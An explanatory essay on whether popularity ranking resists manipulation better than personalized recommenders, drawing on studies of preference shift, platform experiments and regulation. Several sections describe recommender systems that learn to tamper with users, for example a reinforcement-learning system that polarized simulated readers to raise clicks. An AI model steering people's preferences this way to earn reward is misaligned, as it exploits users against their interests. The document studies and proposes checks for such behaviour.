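# Is popularity a safer way to choose content than personalized optimization?

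## Two rules for choosing what people see

Online services hold far more videos, posts, songs and products than anyone could look through, so software decides which of them each person sees, and in what order. The procedure it follows is a selection rule. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, calls such software a "recommender system". In the Council of the EU's text, the term covers any fully or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest information to its users or to set the order or prominence of what it displays. This includes both a chart of the week's most-watched videos and a feed built for one person.

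Popularity charts came before personalized feeds, which date from the 1990s. Acerbi (2016), in *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, notes that top lists were a hallmark of broadcasting before they spread to nearly everything online, with a first chart programme on BBC radio in 1957. Castells and Jannach (2023), in the survey *Recommender Systems*, trace personalized feeds to an email filter that the research laboratory Xerox PARC developed in 1992 and to GroupLens, a 1994 system that recommended news items that like-minded readers had rated highly.

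People worry about manipulation mostly in personalized feeds. A system that has learned what one person responds to may also have learned that person's weaknesses, and showing everyone whatever is most popular looks like a simple way to avoid this. Developers face the same choice when they train AI systems on the approval of many users. Whether popularity is safer depends on what each rule computes.

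### Popularity ranking

Popularity ranking orders items by how many people have chosen or approved them, and gives everyone the same order. The score of item $i$ at time $t$ is a count:

$$\text{pop}(i,t) = \text{number of choices of item } i \text{ before time } t$$

The formula has no variable for the person looking at the list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) use the same definition in their simulation study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Their popularity system represents all users identically, so they all get the same recommendations at any given moment.

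In practice, sites rarely count choices over all time, because older items would keep their lead just by having had longer to collect them. Amazon updates its best-seller list every hour, according to *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (2022), and other sites update theirs daily, weekly or monthly. In *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems* (2020), popularity lists that took time into account predicted people's choices in a well-known set of film ratings at least 70% better than the all-time count.

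What the service counts also matters. Cañamares and Castells (2014), in *Exploring social network effects on popularity biases in recommender systems*, compare a "simple" count of everyone who rated an item with a "relevant" count of only those who rated it well. In their simulation, 4,039 users linked by real Facebook friendships learned about a set of 3,700 items mainly from friends. When users talked more about items they disliked than items they liked, the simple count did worse than picking items at random, because the most-rated items were the ones people were complaining about. The relevant count did better, though enough talk about disliked items hurt it too. Clicks and viewing time, the usual measures of engagement, resemble the simple count because someone may open a video and still think it worthless.

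### Personalized optimization

Personalized optimization uses data about one person to pick the items that will, on the system's prediction, get the strongest response from that person. For each person $u$ it selects

$$i^*_u = \arg\max_{i} f(u,i)$$

where $f(u,i)$ is the predicted response of $u$ to item $i$, given what $u$ has done before, and "arg max" means the item for which that prediction is highest. Castells and Jannach give this as the standard statement of the recommendation problem and call $f$ a utility function. The name can mislead. The response may be a rating, a click or a number of minutes, and they point out that $f$ may also include the provider's profit. Nothing in the formula requires $f$ to measure what is good for $u$.

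The system has to learn $f$ from data. The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, where most cells are empty because most people have never encountered most items. GroupLens predicted a person's missing rating from the ratings of people who had rated other items similarly. Many later systems describe each person by a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item by a list $q_i$, and predict the response by multiplying matching entries and adding the products: $f(u,i) = p_u \cdot q_i$. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, suggest interpreting the entries as genres or themes. If a person has 0.9 for comedy and −0.4 for horror, and a film has 0.5 for both, the predicted response is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25. In practice, systems often learn the numbers from the table of past choices, and the entries need not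 correspond to anything with a name. So personalized optimization, like popularity, usually relies on other people's responses, but it gives most weight to people who resemble $u$.

### Ten viewers

Suppose six of ten viewers like only video A, the other four like only video B, and each has already clicked on the one they like. Popularity ranking puts A first for everyone because it has more clicks, which pleases six people. A coin toss between the videos would please five on average. Personalized optimization puts A first for the six and B first for the four, which pleases all ten.

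That result assumes perfect prediction. If the system predicts correctly for a share $a$ of the ten viewers, it pleases $10a$ of them, and it beats the common list only when $a$ is above 0.6. If nine of the ten had liked A, $a$ would have to be above 0.9. This helps explain why Cañamares and Castells can call ranking by popularity "fairly competitive", and why it is a reasonable fallback for a new user the service has no data on.

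Satisfying the four extra viewers also requires the service to keep a record of each person's responses. Suppose the service earns money by the minute, so that $f$ predicts minutes watched, and it adds a video C, a string of alarming health stories that keeps two anxious viewers watching long after they would like to stop. Personalized optimization now shows C to those two viewers and nobody else, because C has the highest predicted value in their rows. No employee has to decide to target anxious people. The popularity list ranks C last, because only two people choose it, compared with six and four for the other videos.

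This protection works only while the weakness is rare. If C could hold seven of the ten in the same way, the common list would put it first for everybody.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is changing what people believe, want or do by exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes a similar distinction. It describes rational persuasion as offering facts, reasons and evidence that the person can weigh and reject, and manipulation as getting around the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on awareness, describing manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers disagree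 about how to tell manipulation from legitimate influence.

Much of the disagreement is about which ingredients are essential to manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) list four candidates: an incentive to influence people, an intent to do so, covertness, and harm. There is an incentive to show video C, because minutes bring in money. Showing it is probably covert, since the two viewers are unlikely to know why it keeps appearing. They would rather have stopped watching, which is some evidence of harm. Intent is doubtful. Carroll and colleagues would ascribe it to a system only if the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour serves some objective, and they find no agreed way to test for that. If manipulation required intent, a system that only sorts videos by predicted minutes might never qualify, however much its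 users regretted watching. Exploiting a weakness seems the better test for comparing selection rules, because it applies even if nobody planned the result.

Preference shift is a wider category than manipulation. It covers any change in what someone wants that the system caused by what it showed them. People who follow the news change their minds, and some would welcome a feed that got them interested in mathematics. Carroll and colleagues therefore reject the proposal to treat every significant change in preferences as manipulation.

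Akbulut and colleagues also separate two ways in which manipulation harms people. The process is harmful whenever someone tries to manipulate a person, because the attempt disregards that person's right to think the matter through. The outcome is harmful only if the attempt works and the change goes against the person's interests. The four viewers who get video A from the popularity list have suffered neither harm. The list does serve them badly, which is a real but separate drawback of the rule.

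### Three possible manipulators

The system that selects content can also manipulate people, as with video C. It has an incentive to do so whenever its reward depends on how people respond and its choices can change that response. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already put in. They also cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who argues that detailed data about individuals makes them more open to influence tailored to them. Popularity ranking removes most of this opportunity because a plain count is the same for everyone. The operator still decides what to count and over what period.

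Makers of content, however, can manipulate people under either rule. Dean and Morgenstern note that a publisher may design either uniform or personalized content to persuade. If a headline misleads nearly everyone into clicking, both rules reward it. Carroll and colleagues report that platforms have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower. They think it plausible that recommenders had learned to favour such material, though they allow that supply and demand may explain part of its spread.

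Outsiders can also forge the popularity signal. Three fake accounts that choose video B raise its count from four to seven, ahead of A's six. B then tops the list for all ten viewers, though only four of them like it. The same accounts would have less effect on a personalized feed, at least as long as their histories did not resemble those of the six viewers who like A. Some of the literature uses "manipulation" for both this kind of gaming and artificially inflated ratings, which is one reason claims about manipulation-proof rankings are hard to compare.

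Whether popularity ranking is safer therefore depends on who is manipulating and who is harmed. It is safer for the two anxious viewers when the danger is the selecting system, but less safe for the six who like A when the danger is a forger. A forger also harms the honest maker of A, who is not in the audience.

### Mixed cases

Few services run either rule in its pure form. The simplest mixture is the list of what is popular near you. European users who switch off personalization on TikTok, for instance, get what TikTok (2023) describes as a combination of locally relevant and globally popular videos. Such a list counts only the choices of some group $G$:

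$$\text{pop}_G(i) = \text{number of choices of item } i \text{ by members of } G$$

Suppose five of the ten viewers live in a northern town, where four like B and one likes A, and the other five live in a southern one, where everyone likes A. A separate list for each town pleases nine people, and the service needs to know only where each viewer lives. The formula gives plain popularity when $G$ is everyone, and comes close to what GroupLens did when $G$ is the set of people whose past choices are most like those of $u$. *Local Popularity and Time in top-N Recommendation* (2018) uses the second approach, counting popularity among a user's "neighbours", and calls the result personalized popularity.

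The protection against video C weakens as the group shrinks. Suppose one of the anxious viewers is a fan of A and the other is a fan of B. In a group of just those two, C gets two choices and A and B get one each, so C goes to the top. The safety of a local list therefore depends on how broad its groups are, and it matters a good deal whether the service forms them by town or by behaviour.

A personalized feed can also use popularity as an ingredient. The simplest version adds the two scores, $f(u,i) + \lambda\,\text{pop}(i)$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the count weighs. Castells and Jannach report that services use popularity signals deliberately, and that the leading algorithms for learning from other users' choices heavily favour popular items anyway. A selection rule has a popularity bias when it favours such items more than their quality warrants, although Castells and Jannach cite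 work suggesting that some of this tendency to favour popular items is harmless or even useful. A forger who inflates a count can therefore reach people through their personalized feeds too.

The two rules also mix in the data, where the mixing is hardest to see. People mostly choose from what a service shows them, so a count of choices partly reflects what earlier software displayed. Position alone has a large effect. In the simulations of Chaney and colleagues, an item in tenth place gets about 16% of the weight it would get in first place, a figure they set to approximate real click rates. In the example of the ten viewers, a personalized feed that is still learning their tastes might show A to only three of the six who like it, and B to everyone else. If the other three who like A skip B, the service records three choices of A and four of B. Switching to popularity ranking based on that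 record would put B at the top for all ten, although most of them prefer A.

Chaney and colleagues call this problem algorithmic confounding. They simulated communities of 100 users and repeatedly retrained each recommendation method on the choices users had made under its own recommendations. Every method except random selection made users' behaviour more alike than ideal recommendations would have, without a matching gain in benefit to users, and popularity ranking had the strongest effect across the whole population. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most. The simulations assumed fixed tastes and each method was trained on its own output, so they do not directly test a popularity list that inherits its counts from a personalized feed, although the mechanism is the same.

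Castells and Jannach describe methods that can, in principle, correct the counts by dividing each recorded choice by the probability that the system would observe it. In the example, each fan of A had a one in two chance of seeing A, so its three choices count as 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. B's fans were certain to see B, so its four choices still count as 4, and A returns to first place. The estimate becomes erratic when some probabilities are very small. The correction also requires a log of what the old feed showed to each person, which for most large platforms only the company has.

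## Three answers and the points on which they part

People often disagree about popularity ranking because they worry about different problems. Some worry about manipulation by the company that runs the feed, and others about manipulation by content makers and fake accounts. A third group thinks the trouble starts with what the service measures.

### Popularity is safer

The argument has three premises:

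1. A rule that holds no data about a person cannot aim at that person's weaknesses.
2. When everyone gets the same list, anyone can inspect it and criticize it, including on behalf of others.
3. A count has no plan to change the people whose choices it adds up.

If these premises are right, a service that switches to popularity ranking loses most of its power to manipulate people through its choice of content. Few authors defend the whole argument in this form. The premises come from separate debates about privacy, advertising and machine learning, and most people who accept one of them do not call for popularity ranking.

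The premise about personal data has the most support. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish biases that affect most people from weaknesses particular to one person, such as a specific fear or a shortage of money. They argue that would-be manipulators would be far less able to find and use people's weaknesses without detailed profiles. One example is a psychiatrist who advertises to people who seem to be depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst. A billboard with the same text would also reach some depressed people, but the psychiatrist could not time it to their moods. The law professor Paul Schwartz, quoted in the UK government's *Landscape Summary Online Targeting*, argues more generally that people become easier to control as more is known about them.

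Several US lawmakers have adopted this premise. Senator John Thune's office says in *Thune Applauds Senate Passage of His Big Tech Transparency Bill* (2024) that his Filter Bubble Transparency Act would make large platforms offer an "algorithm-free option" that shows information "in an unmanipulated form". Representative Ken Buck, quoted in IAPP's *Proposed Filter Bubble Transparency Act targets algorithms*, likewise objected to manipulation by secret algorithms that run on user-specific data. Both men come close to equating manipulation with the use of personal data, a definition that would not cover a misleading headline at the top of everyone's list.

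The U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025), a discussion draft, is more specific about which user data a system may use. By default, minors would get a system that uses only the information about them that they expressly provided for that purpose. Search terms, saved preferences and approximate location count as provided, but browsing history and inferences about the user do not. The default system could therefore show minors what is popular in their area, but not what is popular among people with similar habits.

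Child-safety groups have gone further. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, sponsored AB 1709, a California law by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal that bars personalized feeds for under-16s from January 2027. Common Sense Media (2026) and Mothers Against Media Addiction also welcomed New York's rules against "addictive" feeds for minors. These groups worry more about compulsive use than persuasion. None of these measures requires platforms to rank by popularity instead. In *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*, Calvert (2026) urges the federal courts to block the California law.

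The premise about a public list comes from research on advertising. *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, by Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, points out that complaints about harmful advertisements have mostly come from bystanders, who recognize the harm because they are not the ones it would fool. For example, a financial adviser reports a fraudulent tax scheme, or a teacher reports a fashion advertisement that plays on teenagers' insecurities. When advertisers target people individually, the teacher may never see what the teenagers see. Milano and colleagues call this loss of shared context epistemic fragmentation, and they extend the point to personalized content in general. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026), a paper on fairness in advertising, notes that personalization can also isolate the people targeted from others in similar situations,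 which makes it harder for them to recognize a harm they share.

A public list helps only if somebody objects and the service responds. Milano and colleagues want people to be able to see what others are shown. Their suggestions include limits on targeting and tools that let researchers collect what different groups see. A personalized feed might offer some of the same protection as a public list if outsiders had good access to it.

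The claim that a count has no plan is the least developed of the three. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) supports the half about personalized systems. Commercial recommenders are designed to get people to click, buy or stay longer. What people do also shapes what they want, so someone who watches a video because the feed suggested it may come to want more like it. The recommender then bases its next suggestion partly on that new behaviour. Franklin and colleagues warn that this loop can escalate and change the person's preferences over time.

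Franklin and colleagues do not discuss popularity counts, so the other half of the argument rests on the formula for popularity, which adds up past choices and does not forecast how an item will change anyone. A feedback loop can still form without such a forecast, because a chart also prompts people to watch things, and Franklin and colleagues list other people's visible behaviour among the influences on preferences. Popularity ranking can therefore shift preferences, but it cannot choose the shift that would make a particular person more profitable.

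### Popularity only moves the danger

Critics of popularity ranking can accept much of this and still deny that people end up safer. They argue that:

1. Popularity ranking rewards whatever exploits weaknesses that most people share.
2. It magnifies early luck, so the items at the top need not be the ones people would have chosen on their own.
3. One forged count reaches the whole audience.

This side can also draw on Susser and colleagues, who list biases such as anchoring, where the first figure people see skews their later judgments, and the bandwagon effect, where people conform to what others have chosen. Content that exploits such biases works without a profile of the viewer. Makers can copy the items that top the chart and try variations, and the chart then promotes the variations that attract the most people. Makers and the service can therefore find what works on a typical person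 without data on any individual.

When people know that a list is ranked by popularity, seeing what others have chosen affects their own choices. This social influence is not always harmful, since other people's choices carry information, but it becomes a problem when most of those people were also following the list.

A video can keep a lead it won by luck. Suppose two equally good videos start with one click each, and every new viewer picks a video with a probability equal to its share of the clicks. The first viewer is equally likely to pick either. The chosen video then has two of the three clicks, so the next viewer picks it with probability 2/3. From then on, its expected share stays at two-thirds however many viewers follow. When a worse video gets ahead by luck and stays ahead because its lead keeps attracting viewers, the result is called lock-in.

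Real viewers also judge for themselves, and whether their judgment corrects for luck depends on how they search. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018) models a market in which people sometimes choose by popularity and sometimes by quality. Relying on popularity usually lowered the average quality of their choices, but moderate reliance raised it when people also explored moderately. *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) finds that under some ranking rules, people who compare even a few items can bring the best ones to the top. People who simply take the top item counteract this, and if there are enough of them, the others cannot correct the ranking.

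The effect of popularity ranking also depends on the platform's structure. In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026), Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues simulated popularity ranking on several kinds of platform and compared it with showing the newest posts first. On platforms where any post could reach anyone, as on TikTok, popularity ranking locked in whatever had come early, good or bad. On platforms resembling Facebook and Twitter, it modestly improved quality. So the premise about luck seems to hold for only some popularity lists.

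Ciampaglia and colleagues mention fake reviews, automated accounts and campaigns that only pretend to have grass-roots support as ways to forge popularity. The number of fake choices needed to take first place depends on the gap to the leader. That gap may be a handful of choices on a new or specialized list. It may be very large on a chart with millions of viewers, which is the best reply to the premise about forgery, although the gap is smaller if the service counts only the past hour.

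### What is counted matters more than how many people are pooled

On this view both sides are arguing about the wrong feature of the system. The premises are:

1. Clicks, minutes and shares record what people did, which is only partial evidence of what they want.
2. Adding up more people's clicks removes chance variation, but it does not remove an error that many of them share.
3. Other measures are less misleading, such as what people say they want, or whether members of opposed groups both approve of an item.

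Franklin and colleagues support the premise about behaviour. They call choices "revealed preferences" and consider them a partial model of what people want, because people have limited time and knowledge and act against some of their own goals. They cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot separate what someone wants from how rationally they pursue it, unless the observer adds assumptions about what people ought to want. For example, the viewing record is the same whether someone who watches alarming health videos until two in the morning loves them or is unable to stop.

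A little algebra shows what pooling does to the error. Write the recorded response of person $u$ to item $i$ as

$$r(u,i) = v(u,i) + w(u,i)$$

where $v$ is the part that reflects what the item is worth to the person and $w$ is the extra response it gets by exploiting a weakness. Suppose a share $s$ of the audience has the weakness, and it adds $k$ minutes of viewing for each of them. A personalized system that predicts their viewing correctly credits the item with all $k$ extra minutes. The average over the whole audience contains $s \times k$. If $k$ is 50 minutes and one person in ten has the weakness, pooling cuts the error from 50 minutes to 5. If nine in ten have it, the error is still 45. Pooling a million people instead of a thousand changes neither figure, whereas a measure with a smaller $k$ helps under both rules.

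Smitha Milli and her co-authors have studied the effects of ranking posts in a feed by what users say they want to see. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn have argued for "bridging" systems, which favour content that builds trust and understanding between opposed groups. Their work is about what to reward, and the claim that this matters more than the number of people pooled is an inference from it. Within popularity ranking, Cañamares and Castells found an advantage in counting only favourable ratings, which suggests the same conclusion.

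Franklin and colleagues note that people may not report their preferences honestly when asked, and that the wording of a question can change the answer. They add that the industry has largely dropped explicit ratings because these predict behaviour less well. That is a poor reason to drop them if behaviour is the misleading measure, but it explains why companies may resist going back. A defender of popularity ranking could also reply that a company that ranks by stated preference still holds user profiles, which it could later use to rank by time spent.

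Some writers look beyond ranking. Mackiewicz (2026), in *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning' We Are Looking For?*, draws on Saeed and colleagues to argue that lawmakers should focus more on how platforms connect people. She thinks a Senate bill that would let minors opt out of personalized recommendations does not address this.

### The questions that divide them

The three answers are partly compatible. Someone could believe that personal data makes manipulation easier, that charts are easy to forge and that clicks are a bad measure. Which rule that person should prefer depends on five largely factual questions:

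1. Does steering people require knowledge of the person? The case for popularity needs this to be true for most of the manipulation that matters. If one sequence of items can push most people in the same direction, withholding personal data protects them much less.
2. How much does tailoring add? A tailored message may persuade better than a generic one, but the relevant comparison is with the best single message for everyone. If the difference is small, a service that gives up personalization loses relevance and gains little safety.
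3. Does popularity track quality? Ciampaglia and colleagues and Gaeta and colleagues define quality by what people would choose without seeing what is popular. By that standard, a misleading headline that nearly everyone clicks has high quality. A chart could track quality perfectly in this sense and still reward manipulation.
4. How cheaply can someone fake popularity? The useful figure is the cost per person misled, compared with the cost of reaching the same people through personalized feeds. It depends on how large the leads are and how well the service detects fake accounts.
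5. Who loses under one list? People with unusual tastes get worse recommendations, and people with unusual weaknesses get protection. These can be the same people. In the example of the ten viewers, the anxious fan of video B no longer gets the alarming health stories, but no longer gets B first either.

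## Whether steering people requires a model of each person

A rule that holds no data about a person cannot target that person's weaknesses, but it may still be able to steer that person. Steering depends on how people's responses change after they see something, and many people may change in the same way. A system could then predict the change and exploit it without knowing anything about the individual.

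### How a planner gains by changing its user

Suppose a feed shows one item at a time, either calm or outrage. The viewer approves of a calm item with probability 0.6. The viewer approves of an outrage item with probability 0.4 for the first three showings and 0.9 after that, having acquired a taste for outrage. Over ten steps, showing only calm items earns an expected 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 approvals, while showing only outrage earns 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5. A system that plans over all ten steps therefore picks outrage. A system that looks only one step ahead picks calm at every step, because it compares 0.6 with 0.4 each time.

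The planner loses 0.2 on each of the first three showings and gains 0.3 on each one after that. It breaks even at the fifth showing, so it has a net gain only if the viewer stays longer.

Researchers usually write such problems as a Markov decision process, $\langle S, A, R, T, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states the system can be in. Here the state is the number of times the viewer has seen outrage.
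- $A$ is the set of actions, here "show calm" and "show outrage".
- $R$ is the reward, here one point for each approval.
- $T$ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after an action. Showing outrage raises the count by one.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the system values later rewards compared with immediate ones.

The system looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns an action to every state, with the highest expected total over $h$ steps:

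$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the one-step chooser, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the planner above. With ten steps, the system chooses outrage once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.76. The formula counts reward earned by changing what someone likes the same as reward earned by finding it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second kind user tampering. They point out that a real system records clicks but cannot observe tastes. In their example, Alice and Bob are students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, though Alice is more likely to click on federal politics next. Recommendations can still change users'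 tastes, which affect their later clicks and so the reward the system earns. A learning algorithm can therefore learn by trial and error to steer users without representing their tastes.

They define a system as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something that the same training would not have taught it to recommend if recommendations could not change preferences. Without that effect, outrage would stay at 0.4 and training would favour calm, so the planner that picks outrage exploits user tampering by this definition.

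The ten-step calculation uses no information about who the viewer is. If everybody responds alike, a planner that has to show everyone the same item also gets 7.5 approvals per person from outrage. Personal data becomes useful when people differ. Suppose only a share $s$ of the audience can acquire the taste, and the rest approve of outrage 40 percent of the time however often they see it. A common feed of outrage then gets $7.5s + 4.0(1-s)$ approvals per person, which exceeds the 6.0 from calm only if $s$ is above 57 percent. A planner with data on each person can show outrage to the susceptible and calm to everyone else, which gets more approvals than showing everyone calm, however few people are susceptible.

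### How a popularity list reaches the same place

Now suppose a list puts first whichever kind of item has the higher approval rate among voters, and a share $p$ of the voters have already acquired the taste for outrage. Outrage's approval rate is

$$0.4(1-p) + 0.9p = 0.4 + 0.5p$$

which exceeds 0.6 once $p$ is above 40 percent. Up to that point the list keeps calm items on top and converts nobody. Past it, the list shows outrage to everyone, three showings convert the remaining voters, and the approval rate climbs to 0.9. Since nobody in the example ever loses the taste, the list does not switch back.

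The list never tampers by Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, because it applies the same formula whether or not what it shows changes viewers. But the viewers still end up with the tastes the planner would have given them.

Something other than the list has to convert the first 40 percent, perhaps a personalized feed on another service or a political campaign. Below that threshold, popularity ranking protects people whom a planner would have converted.

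### What the simulations found

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error what earns the most reward over time, recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on any other article. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75.

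For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. It showed them mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter, which they seldom clicked on, and left-wing articles in the second half, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize centrists, and mostly showed them what they already liked. The same phases appeared with simulated users that were not part of its training.

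The system's model of each person consisted of only six running totals: how many articles it had shown from each source, and how many of those the user had clicked on. These totals were enough to tell users on the left from users on the right. The system needed to tell the two groups apart because the articles that polarized one group were the ones the other group liked.

The gain from tampering was modest. A crude policy earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the one that had the most clicks per showing. Training still repeatedly settled on the tampering policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users, and they acknowledge that their model is far simpler than a commercial service. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find an opportunity to tamper with users if one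 exists.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking for the problem before a company deploys a system. Their method trains a model on users' past choices to infer how preferences change, then simulates how they would change under a new recommender. It scores the items users choose by the preferences users have at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The last two are rough standards for a harmless change.

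The researchers tested this on simulated users who chose more predictably with some tastes than with others, so a recommender could do better by shifting users toward the more predictable tastes. The table shows average totals when the researchers had full access to the users' preferences.

| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
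| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planner earned 31 percent more engagement than the one-step system, but it did so with items that would have been worth roughly nothing to its users as they were at the start. Adding the other two scores to the training objective, as a penalty for shifting users' preferences, largely corrected this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, but it was 30 percent, which is large for a company that sells advertising. As in the user-tampering study, the researchers had built the incentive into the simulation.

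The penalty also requires an estimate of what each person originally wanted. Dean and Morgenstern reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They show how a recommender can choose a mix of items that leaves someone's preferences almost unchanged if the available content is varied enough, but the right mix depends on that person's initial preferences. A rule that uses no personal data therefore can't ensure that it leaves a person's tastes alone, although it also can't target their weaknesses.

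In the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, one-step systems also moved users, though less than the planner did. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019) explain how this happens in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, using a model of a single reader and a news service. The service mostly recommends whichever side of an issue this reader has clicked on at a higher rate, and occasionally tries the other. The reader's opinion $o$ lies between −1 and +1 and moves a little towards every article. The reader clicks on a "for" article with probability $(1+o)/2$.

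Suppose a reader's opinion starts at 0.2, and that the starting opinion and new articles have equal influence. Balanced news would move the opinion to about 0.1. If the service shows only "for" articles, the opinion settles at 0.6 and the chance of a click rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The service has made the reader more partisan and more profitable without making any forecast. Rossi and colleagues found that adding randomness to the recommendations reduced both the effect on opinions and the number of clicks.

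A rising click rate can therefore mean that a system has become better at predicting what people want or that it has changed what they want. *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022) offers a benchmark for separating the two. It calculates users' initial preferences, collects training data, trains an algorithm, lets the algorithm interact with users, and measures how far their choices depart from those preferences. In tests on synthetic and real data, some high click rates came from getting users to choose documents they had not initially favoured. The degree of manipulation depended notably on the training data, especially for the more powerful algorithms.

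### What has happened on real platforms

Some commercial recommendation systems now optimize for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service. These rewards are based on what users do after a recommendation, including deeper engagement in the same session and new uses of the site beyond their established interests. In tests on live users, the rewards improved engagement and retention. Rewarding new interests creates an incentive to recommend items that change what people come back for, although this does not prove tampering.

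Outsiders have trouble establishing whether any such system manipulates its users because, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues note, nearly all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary. Researchers often measure something easier to observe instead. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), for example, tracks how the mix of recommended videos drifts over time, which does not necessarily mean that the person watching has changed.

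In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to share Republican policy priorities, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off. It had no significant effect on party identification or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

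X's algorithm is personalized, but the average shift went in one direction. A general tilt in what the algorithm promotes would explain this at least as well as influence aimed at individuals. The experiment turned the whole algorithm on or off, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

A content rule that ignores the individual is a cleaner test of whether steering people requires a model of each person. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people. For some participants, the extension moved down every post that a language model had classified as strongly hostile or antidemocratic. After a week, they felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a 100-degree scale, than a control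 group did. A parallel experiment that added such posts cooled feelings by 2.48 degrees, but it used one fact about each person, since it added only posts that matched the participant's politics.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Most applied the same content rule to everyone, but one chose news to match each person's topics. Together they narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with recent decades, when the gap grew by an average of 0.6 degrees a year. The effects are small, and the new rules rearranged feeds that the platforms had already personalized, so neither experiment tested a popularity list. The results do indicate that a rule can change people's feelings without a profile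 of each person.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which a campaign to get people to go to bed backfired. The platform had 28 celebrities record videos urging people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users until each person had been shown one. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week and total use by 2.18 percent, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

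Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which learned that people responded well to the celebrities and went on to show them more celebrity entertainment. On this reading, the campaign uncovered an existing taste that the feed had underserved. The same boost for everyone in the group, combined with a recommender that learned from the results, was enough to increase the behaviour the campaign was meant to reduce.

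None of these experiments observed a deployed system accepting fewer clicks now to change someone's taste for later, as the planner does. Users may also resist. In the model in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), people who consume less as their opinions drift can eventually stop recommendations from directly affecting those opinions. This assumes that they notice the drift and mind it.

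### One message for everyone

A separate line of theory removes the personal data altogether. In *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), a person's opinions on several topics form a list of numbers $u$, scaled so that their squares add up to one. Everyone receives the same message, a similar list $v$. The sum of the products of matching entries, $\langle u,v\rangle$, measures how far the person agrees with it. The person's new opinions are

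$$u' = \frac{u + \eta\,\langle u,v\rangle\, v}{\lVert u + \eta\,\langle u,v\rangle\, v\rVert}$$

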